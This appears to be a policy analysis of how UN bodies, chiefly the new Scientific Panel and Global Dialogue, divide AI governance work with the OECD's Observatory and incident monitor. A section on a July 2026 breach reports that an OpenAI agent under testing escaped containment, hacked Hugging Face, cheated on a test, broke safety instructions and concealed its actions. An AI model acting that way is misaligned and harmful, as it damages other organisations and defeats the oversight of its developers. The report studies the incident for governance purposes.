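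Apollo named the OECD's Observatory, along with others in the EU, Québec and Italy, as a source of useful data and a partner. It also said that the functions it proposed for a UN body were distinct from those of existing bodies. This claim is convincing for the first two functions, but the third overlaps with the OECD's Monitor, which Apollo cited in a footnote. Even so, reports from companies would reveal things that the Monitor's news articles cannot. Apollo has a professional interest in evaluations. Its plan is also limited because the UN body would coordinate testing but could not demand access to a company's models.

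A proposal in the magazine Noema for a "Global AI Observatory" makes a similar argument. It credits the OECD's Observatory with mapping national policies and trends, but argues that much about AI remains opaque, "often deliberately". Its first suggestion is a standardised global database of incidents.

### What counts as an incident?

Experts at a workshop in London on 28 February 2024 were less sure that a new incident system would help. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, held the workshop with the UN's Advisory Body and a British research programme. Participants included staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the OECD. The Royal Society's *The United Nations' role in international AI governance* (2024) summarises the discussion without attributing views to anyone.

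According to the summary, it is unclear which incidents are specific to AI. A self-driving car crash, for example, could fall under both AI and transport regulators. Strengthening existing regulators might work better than setting up separate reporting for AI. It is also unclear, according to the summary, what would happen after someone reported an incident to the UN. AI companies would need a reason to cooperate because, unlike airlines, they do not have to share information to operate.

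According to the summary, the IPCC may not be a suitable model for scientific assessment of AI, because AI changes much faster than the evidence on climate. The summary also raises the question of how UN work on future risks would differ from that of the OECD's expert group on AI futures. The Observatory appears only in the footnotes.

One suggestion from the workshop was for the UN to compile an inventory of AI safety and assessment tools. This could easily duplicate the catalogue in the OECD's Observatory, which now lists more than 1,000 such tools and practices.

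### Dividing the work

Pouget and colleagues gave the most detailed answer to who should do what. They argued that no single institution could produce an assessment that was fast, rigorous and acceptable to every government. Representatives of 195 governments approve the IPCC's summary line by line, and a full cycle takes five to seven years. That process wins political support, but it is far too slow for the most advanced AI.

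They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one with governments closely involved, covering benefits as well as risks. Another organisation would host a narrower one on advanced AI, written by independent scientists at least once a year. They considered three possible hosts, including the OECD, which they rated "strong" on competence but "mixed" on independence, robustness to political disputes and global inclusiveness. They mentioned the Observatory only in an appendix, as evidence of the OECD's experience. Their ratings, which they called initial indications, were for hosting a scientific report, not for keeping a policy database.

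Later work made the same distinction. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a white paper from Oxford, aimed to combine "scientific rigor and credibility with political legitimacy and policy impact" in the UN's panel. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had already predicted that several overlapping institutions would govern AI.

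In that kind of system, the Observatory can be useful without doing everything. Policy records can show which countries lack rules for a known risk, and incident reports can suggest what to test next. Pouget and colleagues suggested that the UN could sign a memorandum with the host of the scientific report, formally requesting the report each year as a contribution to the UN's own work. The UN could make the same arrangement for policy data, asking the OECD for an agreed set of records and spending its own limited staff time on the countries that the OECD does not reach.

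## What has the UN built since 2024, and which of these functions does it perform?

The UN has acted on two of its advisers' seven recommendations by setting up the Scientific Panel and starting the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It has no dedicated AI office, though its office for digital technology does part of that job. Unlike the Observatory, neither of the new bodies is tasked with recording AI policies or incidents.

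### From the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325

On 22 September 2024, in the same month as the advisers' final report, the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement between UN members on digital technology. In it, the members decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue on AI governance.

Governments took another eleven months to agree on the details. On 26 August 2025 they adopted resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), without a vote. The text is under four pages long and limits both bodies to non-military AI.

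The Global Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, though the advisers had suggested two meetings. Its co-chairs write a summary of each meeting. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue will also consult governments to try to reach "common understandings" on priorities. The advisers had wanted governments to use these meetings to share serious AI incidents voluntarily, but incidents are not among the seven topics in the resolution. The closest it comes is a general reference to "best practices and lessons learned".

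The resolution does not mention the OECD or the advisers' other five proposals, including the AI office. The General Assembly may reconsider the terms of both bodies at its session that begins in September 2027, so neither is guaranteed to continue.

### Who does the work of the missing office?

Governments asked the Secretary-General to arrange staff support for the Panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources and mandates", drawing on the whole UN system.

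Some distrust between governments and UN officials lay behind this wording. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, June 2026), Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes that governments were unwilling to give the Panel's secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) and preferred to use an existing working group of UN agencies. UN entities were competing for shrinking donor funds, and some lobbied governments to strengthen their own mandates at the expense of others.

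ODET coordinates the secretariat anyway. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists 21 people who supported the panel's work. Nine are from ODET, including its head, Under-Secretary-General Amandeep Singh Gill. Three editors came from the UN University, and nine rapporteurs from other parts of the UN, such as UNESCO, the ITU and the human rights office. This is close to the small core with borrowed staff that the advisers had in mind.

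Existing resources do not seem to have been enough for the Panel's work. The secretariat thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropy, and wrote that the Panel could not have done its job without them. Two of the nine ODET staff worked on fundraising and logistics.

ODET therefore fills only part of the role the advisers designed. Their office would also have reviewed AI policy worldwide, mapped the organisations involved and perhaps kept a repository of laws. The closest equivalent in the resolution is a paragraph that encourages UN agencies to carry out "research, mapping and analysis" within their own mandates and budgets. This is unlikely to produce a policy database, because someone would have to update it every week and no particular agency is required to do so.

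### The Scientific Panel

The resolution set out how to choose the Panel's 40 members. The Secretary-General published an open call and recommended a list, and the General Assembly appointed the members for three years. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff could not apply.

The appointments were more contentious than the resolution. The General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against (Euronews, 2026). Two of the members are nevertheless American.

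Twenty-one of the Panel's members come from OECD countries and 19 from elsewhere, including eight from Africa, based on the nationalities in its report. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

The members first met on 3 March 2026. After a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, they published their preliminary report on 1 July, in time for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Their first full report will follow in 2027, when the Dialogue moves to New York.

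The preliminary report's central argument is that governments face an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence before they can regulate AI well, but by the time it arrives it may be too late to act. One reason is that AI developers know much more about their systems than anyone else, and government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The Panel also found more than 40 types of AI governance instrument in use, from binding laws to voluntary company commitments, and wrote that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness.

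### How much does the Panel rely on the OECD?

The Panel used the OECD as one source among many. It cited the OECD.AI Index in a passage on what countries need in order to benefit from AI, and it cited OECD studies of competition and disinformation elsewhere. It mentioned the AI Incidents Monitor once, alongside a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project, as an example of an incident database. Judging by its address, the footnote link leads to the Observatory's catalogue entry for the AI Incident Database, a different project.

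The report contains no figures from the Monitor or the policy database. The policy database would have been relevant to the Panel's finding that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, but the Panel relied on UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, for that finding. This is understandable, since the OECD's database covers too few of those countries to support such a count.

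The UN may have more use for the OECD's database later. The Scientific Panel plans a short report on whether governance instruments work, and says the evidence on this question "remains thin". The database could help the Panel find policies to study, although it contains little about their results.

The Panel was less enthusiastic about the OECD as a place for discussion. It listed the OECD's partnership with GPAI among several venues, including the AI summits and the standards bodies, and called each of them "thematic, partial and ad hoc". It wrote that a UN platform was "one promising option" for a continuous forum open to every country, and would complement the others.

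### A new definition of AI

The UN's advisers had used the OECD's definition of AI, but the Panel wrote its own. Eryk Salvaggio objected to it two weeks after the report came out. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compared four official definitions:

- In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives".
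- In 2023 the OECD changed this to "explicit or implicit objectives" and dropped the statement that people design AI systems to operate with some autonomy.
- In 2024 the EU kept "explicit or implicit objectives" in its AI Act but restored the reference to design.
- In 2026 the Panel described AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning objectives or designers.

Salvaggio argues that this wording makes AI sound like a living thing and hides the people responsible for it. Because governments everywhere will consult the report, he expects the omission to affect their policies.

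He has a point about the definition, but the rest of the report weakens his case. As he acknowledges, the Panel also wrote that the main causes of harm are decisions about design and deployment. It spent several pages on the few companies that make those decisions. The OECD had removed "human-defined" from its own definition three years earlier.

Different definitions of AI seem unlikely to cause much mismatch between UN and OECD records. Both definitions cover systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions, so they would probably include nearly all the same products.

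### One breach, two kinds of record

The OECD and the Panel handled a July 2026 security breach differently. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI confirmed that the agent was its own and that the company had been testing its models at the time, according to ORX News' *OpenAI agent autonomously conducts cyberattack at tech firm in testing*.

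The AI Incidents Monitor quickly recorded the Hugging Face breach. The first entry, the OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), appeared on 20 July and did not name the developer. The next day a second entry, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), identified the developer as OpenAI and reported that the models had been trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

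The Monitor then kept adding entries, and by 23 August it had at least eight about the breach, including some that combined it with other cases. The human-reviewed AI Incident Database has a single record of the breach, with 12 news reports attached, so incident counts from the two sources would be very different.

The Monitor's entries also contradict one another, and no person compares its AI-written summaries. *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (OECD, 2026) dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (OECD, 2026) dates it to 22 July, six days after Hugging Face made it public. The summary in *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (OECD, 2026) describes break-ins at other companies but then states that no agents left OpenAI's network.

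The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took two months longer and produced an explanation. It published its first thematic brief on 21 September and summarised it in the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). The Panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Researchers had long warned that this could happen when a system has a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it to do so. According to Bengio, all three were present in the July breach.

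The Panel's immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. Its more serious lesson was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Better security around a test would not fix these problems. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned against treating the uncertainty as reassurance. It considered safeguards from aviation and medicine that might also work for AI, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny.

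For a government deciding what to do about AI agents, the Panel's brief is much more useful than the Monitor's eight entries. The breach was already in the news, so the Monitor's speed added little. The Monitor is more likely to help with little-known cases, or with finding other cases like this one.

The Panel released the brief before final editing, and Oweke notes that thematic briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The Panel's mandate is to assess existing research, and it has no right to inspect a company's systems or records. It therefore had to rely on what others were willing to disclose about what happened inside OpenAI.

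### Can the Panel be both independent and influential?

Oweke argues that a scientific body of this kind needs both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and that each can undermine the other. The science looks compromised if governments are heavily involved, but they may ignore the findings if they have no role.

The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity deal with this by letting governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries. During the negotiations over the AI panel, developing countries wanted governments to have a way to guide it. Richer countries opposed this, and the final text has no equivalent of the IPCC's plenary of governments. Oweke calls the resolution vague, because governments could not agree on how the Panel should set its own rules of procedure.

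This lets the Scientific Panel work quickly and freely. It can publish every year, and it says its findings need no UN review or approval. A committee of governments would probably have taken far longer than two months to agree on a text about OpenAI. But governments can more easily disown findings they never approved, and the United States voted against the Panel's membership from the start.

Governments found it easier to agree that the Panel should be independent of technology companies. Even so, by Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Tech Policy Press criticised the preliminary report for naming the Panel's donors without saying how much they gave or how the Panel manages their influence.

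Four days after the brief on OpenAI, the British newspaper Byline Times published Ahmed's (2026) investigation, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*. It reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies whose systems the Panel assesses. According to Ahmed, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the newspaper raised the matter.

Such ties do not show that anyone influenced the findings, and the brief was critical of OpenAI. But a critical tone does not rule out influence. Salvaggio argues that warnings about dangerously powerful AI work as free advertising for the companies that build it.

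The rules leave room for this kind of dispute. Resolution 79/325 requires candidates to disclose all their conflicts of interest when nominated, and members to keep doing so. But it does not require anyone to publish those disclosures or specify who decides when a conflict is serious enough to exclude a member from a piece of work. Publishing the disclosures and the size of each donation would let outsiders judge for themselves.

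### Who does what now

Neither the resolution nor the preliminary report provides for formal cooperation with the OECD or mentions the joint policy database that the OECD offered in 2024. But the OECD sent a submission to the organisers of the Global Dialogue, the Panel cites OECD work, and the UN and the OECD both take part in the GlobalPolicy.ai platform.

Scientific assessment is now close to the two-report system that Pouget and colleagues proposed in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) is a separate assessment produced outside the UN, with a secretariat at Britain's AI Security Institute. Bengio has a leading role in both this report and the UN Panel's, which cites it repeatedly.

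Compliance monitoring remains the largest gap. The Scientific Panel notes that companies selling high-risk AI systems in the EU will have to report serious incidents, but this EU legal duty does not apply worldwide. The OECD's first analysis of voluntary company reports under the Hiroshima process drew on submissions from 20 organisations.

| Function | Outside the UN | At the UN |
|---|---|---|
| Policy tracking | The OECD's policy database | No body has this task, though agencies may map policies within their own budgets |
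| Incident records | The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and the AI Incident Database | No regular record, but the Scientific Panel has published a brief on one breach |
| Scientific assessment | The International AI Safety Report | The Scientific Panel's annual reports and thematic briefs |
| Intergovernmental discussion | The OECD and GPAI, the G7 and the AI summits | The Global Dialogue, once a year |
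| Compliance monitoring | National and EU authorities for their own laws, and voluntary company reports to the OECD | Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue has the power to do this |
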